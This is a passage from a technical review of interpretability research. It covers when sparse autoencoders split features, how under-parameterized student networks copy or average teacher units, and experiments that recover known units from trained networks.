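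He found violations when he applied the same SAE to text unlike its training data. French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced them, but English Wikipedia did not. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text fires on most of French Wikipedia, so a latent for grammatical words such as "as" and "like" fires there only when the foreign-word latent is also active. On OpenWebText, the foreign-word latent is almost always off when the grammar latents in such pairs fire. Applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, with 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10, but none at layers 7 and 9.

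These violations show that pairs can fail the test, but passing is easy. A child that is active on 1% of tokens with strength 1 has a mean activity of 0.01. If its direction is perpendicular to the parent's, the pair passes when the child reaches 0.01 on even one token where the parent is off. The 14 million pairs therefore rule out strict nesting among the more common latents, but many pairs could still be nested with occasional exceptions.

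### Whether splitting ever ends

The reasoning behind the comparison of 2 with 1.41 applies to any input that activates two latents with different directions. A new latent aligned with that input would reconstruct it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. With an unlimited supply of latents, an optimal dictionary therefore activates at most one direction per input.

This does not always require one latent per input, because inputs on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent and activate it to different degrees. Dorrell shows that the narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray needed to reach the data. For a single varying number there are only two rays, up and down, and he confirmed this by optimising ten latents, of which only two became active. One latent is enough if the number is at its minimum more than half the time. On two-dimensional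 data in the shape of a cross, a dictionary of 30 latents used four.

Dorrell also gives a stopping rule. He writes the penalty as 2λ times the activity, so λ is half the penalty weight. Suppose one input's residual, the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild, has length r. A new latent pointing along the residual with a small activity a changes the loss on that input by

(r − a)² − r² + 2λa = 2a(λ − r) + a²

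This is negative for small a whenever r is greater than λ. New latents therefore stop helping only when no input's residual exceeds λ. A locally optimal dictionary that meets this condition is globally optimal.

Splitting can't end while a dictionary still combines latents, because it ends only when the residual's length is at most λ. The L1 penalty shrinks each active latent until the residual along its direction is λ, so two perpendicular active latents leave a residual of length √2·λ. The GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell tested has about 65 active latents per token. If they were perpendicular and optimal, the residual's length would be about 8λ, so this SAE is far from the point where splitting ends.

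Some features have infinitely many rays. Suppose a network represents the day of the year, or another cyclical quantity, as a position on a circle of radius 1. With four evenly spaced latents, the most total activation needed to represent any point on the circle is 1.41. With 8 latents it is 1.08, with 16 about 1.02 and with 32 about 1.005. More latents always help, but by less each time, because each doubling cuts the excess above 1 to roughly a quarter. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a similar result for SAEs trained on a toy circle, where covering the circle with more and narrower latents, called tiling, lowers the loss slightly. The dictionary width therefore determines how many pieces a continuous feature is split into.

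A dictionary may also divide common features while it still lacks rare ones. Suppose λ is 0.1 and all features are perpendicular with strength 1. A latent for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. A latent for the sum of two features that already have latents lowers it by only 0.11 each time they occur together. The latent for the pair still lowers the average loss more if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises the same concern about tiling.

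Features can also divide in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes synthetic tests on mixtures of known curved features, in 128 dimensions with 512 latents. A small group of latents captured each feature best when about four latents were active per input. When no small group captures a feature, it can undergo "shattering" into latents that share almost no inputs, or "dilution" across many latents that overlap. Only shattering resembles the neat division of a category into subcategories.

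### When a split shortens the description

If sparsity always rewards another split, it can't say when a split is worthwhile. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different criterion: the number of bits needed to send someone the latents' activities. Each active latent takes B bits for its strength, plus enough bits to say which of the D latents it is, so one input needs at most about

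(number of active latents) × (B + log₂D)

Widening the dictionary lowers the first factor but raises the second. For the GPT-2 SAE just mentioned, with 65 active latents out of about 25,000 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the raw activation vector. At the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text has one active latent, and the formula gives about 2,006 bits. That is more than the ordinary SAE needs, even without counting the impossibly large dictionary itself. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 instead of 2,006 because they multiply the two terms in the bracket rather than adding them.)

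They apply the idea to two features, A and B, that are each present or absent. Without a split, each feature has its own latent, and an average of p_A + p_B latents are active per input, where p_A and p_B are the frequencies of A and B. Using three latents instead, for "only A", "only B" and "both", lowers that average by the frequency of "both". The split is always sparser, but it saves bits only if A and B are sufficiently correlated.

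The table shows this calculation for features that each occur on 10% of inputs. The values in bits are entropies, the average message length needed to say whether each latent is active.

| How often A and B occur together | Correlation | Active latents, unsplit → split | Bits, unsplit → split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.938 → 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.938 → 0.685 |

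At these frequencies, the split breaks even at a correlation of about 0.16, so many splits still meet the criterion. It mainly rules out latents for chance combinations.

The sparsity penalty favours splitting nested features, but Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that description length favours a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE has separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". A code that first says whether there is an animal, and only then whether it is a bird, always needs fewer bits. The difference can be small. If 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those are birds, the hierarchical code needs 0.569 bits per input and the separate latents need 0.573. The saving requires a decoder with the hierarchy built in, so that a child latent can be active only if its parent is.

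They also trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAE had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset, the narrowest had small fragments, and the one with the shortest description had strokes that several digits share. Choosing the shortest description gave the decomposition that most people would call sensible, although digits are much simpler than language model activations.

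### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Under some conditions, an SAE also provably finds the true features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the network's features occur independently and that no two of their directions form an angle of less than 90°. They prove that, as the features become extremely rare, the optimal SAE with as many latents as features has one latent for each, and that this solution is unique. Almost every input then contains at most one feature, so there are hardly any combinations to represent.

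Recovery can fail badly when features are active at the same time. In one example from Cui and colleagues, features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, because the second and third point in opposite directions and largely cancel.

The theorem is consistent with Dorrell's result because its assumptions exclude the cases that lead to splitting. Nested features violate the independence assumption, since a labrador always occurs with a dog, however rare labradors are. The restriction on angles is also severe, since by Dorrell's count a space can hold at most twice as many directions that meet it as the space has dimensions. For a wider SAE, Cui and colleagues prove only that the true features plus unused latents are one optimal solution, and leave open what else the spare latents could do.

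*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap by approximating the reconstruction error one feature at a time, which is accurate when features are very rare. Recovering every true feature brings this approximate loss close to zero if the feature directions overlap little. But with more latents than features, other solutions also reach zero, and some contain no true feature at all. The current version of the paper doesn't support the claim Dorrell cites it for, that only true recovery minimises the loss. Neither theory includes an L1 penalty, so neither contains the incentive behind the 2 and 1.41 arithmetic.

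### Optimal dictionaries and trained ones

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies them may still not be optimal. They also ignore the encoder, and a standard SAE's one-step encoder can't always produce the activities that are best for its decoder. This matters most in the wide limit, where a ReLU latent meant for one ray among many close neighbours will also fire on long enough vectors along some of those neighbours. Splitting in a real SAE may therefore become untidy or stop reducing the loss well before each ray has its own latent.

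Training may also stop short of the optimum. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two features and two latents, in which one latent responds equally to both features and the other is dead. The gradient is zero, although the loss is not at its minimum. They argue that feature hierarchies create similar stopping points that look like absorption, so a trained SAE may contain an absorbed latent because training got stuck, rather than because the latent lowers the loss.

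*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a more serious discrepancy. For one parent and one child, the proven optimum has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of the two, as in the labrador example. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to all of the features in parent-child pairs. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent for the sum of a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents matched no feature closely, and the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. The result may not extend to sparser data or other SAE designs, because the data were fairly dense, with up to about eight features active at once, and every SAE used a plain ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty.

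## Theory of networks with too few units: how added width separates merged features

The theorems on copies assume a student that fits its teacher perfectly. A student with fewer units than the smallest network that computes the target can't do this, so the theorems don't apply to it. Copies would also be wasteful in such a student, because merging them would free a unit for a part of the target that the student doesn't yet fit.

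A student network with fewer units than its teacher must use one unit to do the work of several teacher units, or fail to reproduce part of what the teacher computes. Superposition can avoid this if features are rare, but much of the theory below concerns units that respond to nearly every input.

### Copying and averaging

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, study a teacher with r units whose incoming weight vectors v₁, …, vᵣ are perpendicular and have length 1. Its outgoing weights are all 1, and it has no biases. The student has m < r units and learns both its incoming and outgoing weights. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the error is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over that whole distribution, so there is no finite training set to overfit.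 The main proofs are for the activation function σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function similar to tanh.

A student with one unit has to average. Wherever the gradient is zero and the unit is in use, its incoming vector lies along the line through v₁ + … + vᵣ, at equal angles to all the teacher's vectors. Şimşek and colleagues prove this for erf, tanh, sigmoid, softplus and ReLU. For erf they also find the exact optimum, which has an outgoing weight of r, an incoming vector of length 1/√(2r − 1) and an error of

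L(r) = r/3 − (2r²/π)·arcsin(1/(2r))

With more student units, the natural candidates are "copy-average" solutions, which assign a separate group of teacher units to each student unit. A student unit copies its teacher unit if the group has one member and otherwise averages the group as just described. For erf, every such arrangement has zero gradient, and if the groups cover the whole teacher, its error is the sum of the groups' errors. With m student units, the best such arrangement has m − 1 copies and one unit that averages all the remaining teacher units.

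That proof covers only copy-average solutions, so some other arrangement might be better. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that no other arrangement is better when the student is much narrower than the teacher. In their simulations with 8, 12 and 16 student units, training always reached the best copy-average solution when m was below about 0.46r. Above about 0.6r, it always reached a different solution, in which each student unit approximately copies a different teacher unit, with small adjustments to compensate for the uncopied teacher units. This solution has lower error than the best copy-average solution only above about 0.75r, so between about 0.6r and 0.75r training consistently reached the worse of the two.

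The evidence for ReLU students with several units is numerical. Exact copy-average solutions generally don't have zero gradient, but the best runs ended near them when the student was narrow enough. With 12 student units, the best run was close to a copy-average solution when the teacher had 32 units, and had adjusted copies when the teacher had 16 or 24.

### Students of a four-unit teacher

The erf formula gives the following errors for a teacher with four units.

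| Student units | Best copy-average solution, or perfect fit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One average of four | 0.057 |
| 2 | One copy, one average of three | 0.041 |
| 3 | Two copies, one average of two | 0.023 |
| 4 | Four copies | 0 |
| 5 | A perfect fit with one surplus unit | 0 |

In the two-unit student, the averaging unit has the incoming vector 0.26·(v₂ + v₃ + v₄) and an outgoing weight of 3. With a third unit, the incoming vector becomes 0.41·(v₃ + v₄) and the outgoing weight becomes 2. With a fourth, the incoming vector is v₄. Each added unit therefore removes one teacher unit from the mixture. The fifth unit is the first surplus one, and it must duplicate or cancel, as in the theory of perfect students.

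Sharing the work evenly would be worse. If the two-unit student averaged two pairs, its error would be 2 × 0.023, or about 0.046.

Which of the teacher's units get merged is also arbitrary, because the units are interchangeable. A two-unit student has four equally good choices of which unit to copy, and a three-unit student has six choices of which pair to merge. Until the student has four units, retraining it from another seed can produce a different mixture.

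Training may not find the solutions in the table. The three-unit student has 0.75 times as many units as its teacher, and larger students at that ratio ended with adjusted copies. But a two-unit student reached the copy-average solution for a three-unit teacher, so the thresholds may not hold for such small networks.

Even a student with enough units can fail to separate the mixture. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated ReLU students of a 17-unit teacher from 10,000 random starting points, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. Students with 17 units often got stuck with some units pointing away from the teacher's vectors and the others compensating. Some students with 18 units also got stuck, but almost all those with 19 units came close to zero error. Surplus units may help training find the separate units, even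 though 17 are enough for the solution.

### When averaging works

The errors in the table are small compared with the teacher's mean squared output of 4/3. A single unit accounts for about 96% of this value. Erf is nearly linear over the range of most inputs, so the teacher's sum of erf units is also nearly linear, and one unit can approximate it.

To see when averaging works, split the activation function into components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for normally distributed inputs. Suppose a student unit points along the average of ℓ perpendicular teacher directions. For the component of degree q, it can remove at most

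ℓ^{2−q}

of the error, in units where a copy of one teacher unit removes 1. At degree 1 the average removes ℓ, which is the whole error. At degree 2 it does no better than a copy, and at degree 3 it removes only 1/ℓ. About 95.5% of erf's mean square is of degree 1 and the rest is of degree 3 or higher. This explains the mixed solution: one averaging unit takes care of the linear part of everything the copies leave out, and the other units are more useful as copies.

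If an activation function has no low-degree components, a narrow student omits teacher units instead of merging them. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves this for functions whose lowest-degree component has degree 4 or more. The teacher's units have perpendicular input weights but unequal outgoing weights. A student with slightly more than P units recovers the strongest P teacher units, roughly in order of strength, while its remaining units stay near zero. If the pth outgoing weight is proportional to 1/p, doubling the student's width roughly halves the error that remains after long training. The extra units learn teacher units that were missing before, rather than separating merged ones.

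The amount of data also limits how much added width helps. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) estimates how many teacher units any method could recover from a limited number of noisy examples, using a non-rigorous calculation checked numerically. If the outgoing weights fall as 1/p, recovering twice as many units takes about four times as much data. In their experiments with a 100-unit teacher, the test error fell as the student's width approached the estimated number of recoverable units and rose once the width exceeded it.

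### Rare features and larger models

A feature's importance to a language model depends partly on how often the feature is useful. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models acquire discrete skills in order of how often prediction requires them, and that a model's size limits how many it can acquire. They tested this on 500 artificial subtasks that occurred with unequal frequencies. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an even or odd sum. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The order was noisier across widths than across dataset sizes, possibly because each network's starting weights influenced which subtasks it learned.

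The evidence from language models is more tentative. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. If discrete skills exist, most predictions must therefore depend on more than one skill.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derive a similar ordering exactly for a linear network that performs several tasks. The tasks share a layer of width N, each task needs several features, and all the features are perpendicular. A feature's strength measures how much its task's error falls when the network represents that feature, and its utility is this strength multiplied by the task's frequency. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

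Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network therefore represents none of the rare task's features at width 4 and only the strongest one at width 5.

A narrow network can start to learn a rare feature and then lose it. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches and then presented it in larger batches, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Between batches, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned, while wide ones kept it and built on it. The researchers also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text into which they had inserted artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the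 larger models learned the rarer tasks. Huang and colleagues present this as one of several complementary reasons why larger models learn more. They did not test models trained for unusually long.

This account can explain why a small model represents dogs but not labradors, since text can't mention labradors more often than dogs. It does not explain why a broad detector would disappear, because a network of width N + 1 keeps every feature that a network of width N keeps. The theorem also determines only the space that the kept features span. Rotating the network's N directions within that space leaves the error unchanged, so the theorem doesn't predict what any single unit represents.

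### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse how a network learns categories that do form a hierarchy. The network is linear and computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x identifies an item, such as a canary, and ŷ is a list of its predicted properties. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. The strength s of a mode measures how much of the data it explains. If the weights start small, learning a mode takes a time of about

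(τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

where ε is the mode's initial size in the network and τ depends on the learning rate.

In a version of their toy data, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The mode for what all four share has strength 2.65, the mode separating animals from plants has strength 1.73, and the modes separating canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1. With ε = 0.001, the network learns the first mode after about 3.0τ, the second after about 4.3τ and the last two after about 6.9τ. Broad distinctions therefore appear before fine ones, a pattern called progressive differentiation.

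The effect depends on having two layers of weights. With a single layer, the corresponding times are 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so all the distinctions appear at about the same time. The effect also depends on the data, because an intermediate distinction can be stronger than a broader one if its categories are especially unlike each other.

Between 4.3τ and 6.9τ, the network treats the canary and the salmon almost identically and gives each a value of about ½ for flying. Once it learns the mode that separates them, the salmon's value falls to 0. Şimşek and colleagues saw a related sequence in their erf students, whose units first approached the average of the whole teacher and later specialised.

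Progressive differentiation describes how one network changes during training, not how a small model differs from a large one. The two are connected in linear networks, because a network with N hidden units can represent at most N modes. With two hidden units, the toy network would never separate the canary from the salmon, however long it trained. Huang and colleagues likewise expect a network to learn features during training in the same order that added width makes room for them. Language models are not linear, so whether this holds for them is an empirical question.

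Of these theories, this one comes closest to split concepts, since two kinds of animal share a representation in a narrow network and have different ones in a wider network. But the wider network also has the direction that separates animals from plants, and adds finer distinctions along other directions, so a researcher who looked for "animal" would find it at both sizes.

### Mixtures and categories

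A merged unit in the copy-or-average theory need not correspond to any category. If the four teacher units responded to capitals, French, dates and computer code, a two-unit student would merge three of them, and separating those three later would not divide a broader concept into narrower ones. The teacher's units form no hierarchy, so no grouping is more natural than another.

Similar teacher units would change this. For two erf units whose incoming vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, a single averaging unit can reach an error of

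2/3 + (4/π)·arcsin(c/2) − (8/π)·arcsin((1 + c)/4)

This error is 0.023 for perpendicular units but only 0.002 at c = 0.8. If a teacher has two pairs at c = 0.8, one for two breeds of dog and one for two kinds of tree, and the pairs are perpendicular to each other, a two-unit student could average each pair for a total error of 0.004. It would then have one unit for dogs and one for trees. A four-unit student could have a unit for each breed and each kind of tree, and no unit for dogs in general.

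That would be a split concept in the full sense, but the copy-average theorems require perpendicular teacher units, so they do not cover this case.

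## Experiments in which the true units or features are known

The theorems describe which solutions exist, but only experiments can show how often training reaches them. In the clearest experiments, the researcher builds the target out of known units or features, trains a network or an SAE without giving it those units or features, and then checks whether they reappear.

### Students with a few spare units and with many

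To accompany their theorems on copies, Şimşek and colleagues trained students to imitate a teacher with two inputs and four hidden units. The training inputs were the 1,681 points of a square grid. The students had either 5 or 45 hidden units, and each size was trained from 50 random settings of the weights. The researchers first used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, then a more exact optimiser that could reduce the error almost to the limits of computer arithmetic.

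The 45-unit students consistently reached a perfect fit. Only a fraction of the 5-unit students did, although the task needs only four units. The same thing happened with a teacher with three hidden layers of four units each, where students with only a little surplus width typically failed.

A further experiment used the sum of softplus and a rescaled sigmoid, an activation function to which the theorem on perfect students applies without exceptions. The teacher again had four units, the students had ten, and all 50 students reached an error below 10⁻¹⁶. Each student needed only four units, so 300 of the students' 500 hidden units were surplus. Every unit was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group with no joint effect, as the theorem requires. Of the surplus units, 34 had zero outgoing weights on their own, and 54 formed cancelling pairs, with equal incoming weights and opposite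 outgoing weights. The other 212 were extra copies or belonged to larger cancelling groups.

In Tian's experiments, most surplus units ended up with small outgoing weights. In his smallest example, the teacher had two ReLU units and the student had six. During training, some student units came to match the teacher's two, and the outgoing weights of the others shrank towards zero. He then trained students with 10, 20, 50 or 100 units on a teacher with 10, using 32 seeds for each size. For every student unit, he compared the size of its outgoing weights with its highest correlation with any teacher unit. Units that matched no teacher unit well had small outgoing weights. Cancelling pairs with large weights would have been visible in this comparison, so they must have been rare. Tian's students had a different activation function from the earlier ones and were trained on small random batches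 instead of the whole dataset. The experiments don't show which difference matters.

Tian also varied the strength of the teacher's units by making the outgoing weights in a 20-unit teacher decrease from the first unit to the last. He counted a teacher unit as recovered if its activations had a correlation above 0.95 with those of some student unit. Students recovered the strong units quickly and the weak ones very slowly or not at all. Wider students recovered more of the weak units. Students with exactly 20 units had enough capacity for a perfect fit but did not reach one even after long training.

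Two students can therefore differ because one or both have not finished learning, a possibility that the exact theorems do not cover. If training stops early, both students will probably have the strong units, but either may lack a weak one.

### Recovering a teacher from several students

Martinelli and colleagues use seed stability to recover the units of an unknown teacher. The needed units should recur in every successful student, and the surplus ones should not. Their procedure, Expand-and-Cluster, has six steps:

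1. Train a series of ever wider students on the teacher's outputs, each only briefly, to find a width at which the error gets close to zero. Most of the experiments used four times the teacher's width.
2. Train several students of that width from different seeds, and reduce the error as far as possible.
3. Pool the incoming weight vectors of the first hidden layer from all the students, and group similar vectors into clusters. For ReLU, similarity depends only on the angle between vectors. If the activation function allows reversed units, first give all the vectors a consistent sign.
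4. Discard clusters that are too small, because their units do not recur across students. In one experiment, a cluster needed at least half as many members as there were students. Also discard clusters whose members point in clearly different directions.
5. Replace each remaining cluster with a single unit, taken from the student with the lowest error. If some units may be reversed, fit a linear function to correct for them.
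6. If the teacher has more hidden layers, use the outputs of the reconstructed layer as inputs, train new students for the rest of the network, and repeat. Finally, adjust all the weights together.

The repeated training in the last step is necessary because units in higher layers align with the teacher's units only when the error is lower than training can reach in practice.

Martinelli and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 artificial teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and between 2 and 32 inputs. They deliberately made the problems hard by giving many of the units parallel boundaries, so that the output resembled a checkerboard. Teachers with random weights are easier, because random weight vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular.

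For one teacher with four units and four inputs, none of the 20 trained students with four units reached zero error. Clustering students with 8, 16 or 32 units recovered exactly four units, with an error of zero to machine precision. Students four times as wide as the teacher led to a correct reconstruction for 118 of the 150 teachers (79%). Of these reconstructions, 111 had the right number of units. The other seven had up to four extra units, which were easy to recognise because their effect was constant or zero. Recovery became harder as the number of teacher units per input increased.

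The next teachers were networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units, trained to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) or everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). For 10 of the 15 teachers in the main comparison, the reconstruction had an overhead of less than 10% in layer size, which is how Martinelli and colleagues summarise the results. The other five reconstructions had 11%, 12%, 17%, 28% and 92% too many units. The 92% excess was for a ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10, whose reconstruction had about 123 units instead of 64.

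The units that matched the teacher's were fairly accurate even then. The average cosine distance between a teacher unit and its counterpart was 0.0024, or an angle of about 4°. Over all 15 teachers, the equivalent angle ranged from about half a degree to 10°. So the procedure is better at finding the teacher's units than at rejecting other units. For ReLU on CIFAR-10, recurring across students was weak evidence that a unit belonged to the teacher.

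The students do not need the teacher's training images. When they learned from an MNIST teacher's responses to pictures of clothing, the reconstruction was about as accurate, with 11% too many units. Three pruning methods, which remove weights or units from a single student rather than comparing several, could not reach the teacher's size without a much larger error.

### How common near-copies are

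Expand-and-Cluster is designed for students with a small but non-zero error, in which the copies are only approximate. The results on image-trained teachers show that nearly every teacher unit has at least one near-copy among the students. They do not show how many of a student's surplus units are near-copies, because the procedure replaces each cluster with one unit.

In one small problem, the 50 perfect students with ten units each had 300 surplus units in total. At most 212 of these, or 71%, were extra copies, and the true number is lower if any of the 212 belonged to larger cancelling groups. For a student with a non-zero error, the share of surplus units that are copies also depends on how closely two units must agree to count as copies.

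A rate is even harder to give for real data. Tian repeated his experiment with a convolutional network, which applies each of its units, called channels, at every position in an image. His teacher had four hidden layers of 64 channels. He trained it on CIFAR-10, removed its weaker channels, and trained wider students on its outputs. Students with more surplus channels matched the teacher better in every layer and classified new images more accurately. But he measured the match by finding each teacher channel's highest correlation with any student channel and averaging these values. A wider student has more channels to compare, so the average can rise even if the student has learned no better. The average also doesn't measure how many student channels match each teacher channel.

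In both studies the images were real, but the students learned from another network's outputs. A network trained directly on labelled images has no teacher to compare it with. A researcher can still count its pairs of nearly collinear units, but some of those pairs may compute something that neither unit could compute alone, like the sharp step described earlier.

Copies can form even when a student has no units to spare, so they don't prove that a network is wider than its task requires. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) analysed a student with two ReLU units learning from a teacher with two, with no biases and unlimited normally distributed inputs. They assumed that the student's outgoing weights are always optimal, which leaves only the directions of its two units to learn. If the teacher's outgoing weights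 have opposite signs, training can end with both student units aligned with the same teacher unit and the other teacher unit unmatched.

### Teachers that are easy or hard to learn

The main experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues test how much success depends on the arrangement of the teacher's units. They compared three kinds of teacher:

- In the first, the incoming weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half of the outgoing weights are positive and half negative.
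- In the second, the incoming weights are random draws from a normal distribution, as in many theoretical studies, and there are no biases.
- In the third, all the incoming weight vectors lie within 22.5° of a common direction, and all the outgoing weights are positive.

Each student had as many units as its teacher. The table gives the share of 1,500 training runs that reached a perfect fit, for ReLU networks with two inputs.

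| Teacher units | Very different units | Random units | Similar units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

In these experiments, the student often failed to separate similar units. These might have seemed the easiest, because the student could first learn their common direction and then separate them, much as Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns "animal" before it distinguishes the canary from the salmon. Softplus and tanh gave similar results. Both the directions and the signs mattered, since changing only one removed most of the advantage of the very different units.

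The students failed in two ways. When the teacher units were similar, some student units tended to go off-bound (their boundaries drifted outside the data). When the teacher units were very different, failed students more often had all their boundaries inside the data but in the wrong places.

Drifting depends partly on the starting weights. In a test with one teacher unit and one student unit, no student succeeded if its outgoing weight started with the wrong sign. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore made the outgoing weights learn faster and the hidden biases learn more slowly, so that a unit could correct its sign before it drifted. This raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher, whereas switching to Adam did not.

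These failures come from training, since a student as wide as its teacher can always represent a perfect solution. They complicate any comparison between models of different sizes. If a small model has one unit where a large one has two similar units, the small model may be too narrow for both, or it may be wide enough but have failed to separate them.

### Dividing a unit that does two jobs

Duplicating a unit leaves a network's function unchanged, while separating a merged unit should improve it. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested separating merged units on a task with known features. The input is a list of bits, arranged in clauses of four. A clause is satisfied if all four bits are 1, and the network has to determine whether at least one clause is satisfied. No bit belongs to more than one clause, so each clause is a separate feature.

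Suppose a single unit has to detect two clauses:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈ − 3)

If the first four bits are 1 and the others are 0, the unit outputs 1, as it should. It also outputs 1 if two bits of each clause are 1, although neither clause is then satisfied. Two smaller units avoid this mistake:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) + ReLU(x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈ − 3)

This sum is positive only if a clause is satisfied. The smaller units share no inputs, so their incoming weight vectors are perpendicular, whereas those of copies are collinear. Together, the smaller units have as many incoming weights as the original unit.

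Kong and colleagues made this change to whole networks. They trained an ordinary network, then replaced each hidden unit with two or four smaller ones and divided its incoming weights among them. Each smaller unit kept the original bias and outgoing weights. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights constant. They then trained the original and the widened networks further. When they divided a unit, they either kept the bits of each clause together or divided the bits at random.

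With eight clauses and eight hidden units, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy on new inputs. Dividing each unit in two raised this to 99.4% when the clauses stayed together and to 88.7% when the division was random. The incoming weights may explain these differences. A unit that detects a clause should have positive weights on the clause's four bits, a negative bias and a positive outgoing weight. The original network had this pattern clearly for only four of the eight clauses, while the network with clauses kept together had it for all eight.

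Random division helps because two clauses are unlikely to stay together in the same smaller unit. Kong and colleagues estimate that dividing each unit in two makes this about 128 times rarer. But division can also break up a single clause. If each unit's 32 inputs are split at random into equal halves, a given clause stays whole about 10% of the time, so over eight units there is a 43% chance that no smaller unit receives the whole clause. This may explain much of the difference between 88.7% and 99.4%.

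The improvement was generally larger when the network had fewer units for a given number of clauses. With eight units, it grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 clauses, then levelled off. Two measures of interference also changed as expected. The representations of different clauses overlapped less, and each had a larger share of the network's capacity. Both changes correlated strongly with the gains in accuracy.

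This is good evidence that merged features can limit a network's performance and that separating them helps. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a network simply gets wider, because Kong and colleagues made the division themselves and, in the most successful version, used their knowledge of the clauses to do it. Also, every unit in an ordinary wide network can have a weight on every input.

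### Dictionaries for a network with a known task

For SAEs, the corresponding question is whether the number of features stops growing as the dictionary gets wider. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a small version of Michaud and colleagues' parity problem, with three tasks of four bits each. The network had 64 hidden units, and the SAEs had from 32 to 1,024 latents.

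They did not simply count the latents. For each latent i, they computed its share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs, and then an effective number of features based on the entropy of those shares:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A latent that never activates does not add to F.

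The result depended on the weight of the L1 penalty. At 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary widened. At 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. The growth under a weak penalty is consistent with Dorrell's stopping rule, because with a smaller penalty weight, a smaller remaining error is enough to justify another latent.

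F can't show what kind of division took place. If two latents have equal shares, F = 2. Replacing one of them with two narrower latents that each have half its activity raises F to 2.83. Replacing it with two exact copies that divide its activity equally raises F by the same amount, and an L1 penalty does not prevent such copies. The levelling-off is also ambiguous, because the SAE may have found all the features or its additional latents may never have become active.

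The parity experiment also provides weaker ground truth than the teacher-student experiments. Bereska and colleagues chose the tasks, but the network learned its own way of solving them, so the features it uses were not specified in advance. The known tasks limit how many features could be meaningful, but they don't determine the correct number.

Bereska and colleagues could check F more reliably in 100 toy networks that each squeeze 20 known features into 5 units. They calculated F for each network both from its own weights and from an SAE with 40 latents, and the two values had a correlation of 0.94. The agreement was worse when the penalty was extreme or the dictionary was very wide. They recommend comparing F only between networks analysed with the same SAE settings, because changing the settings shifts all the values.

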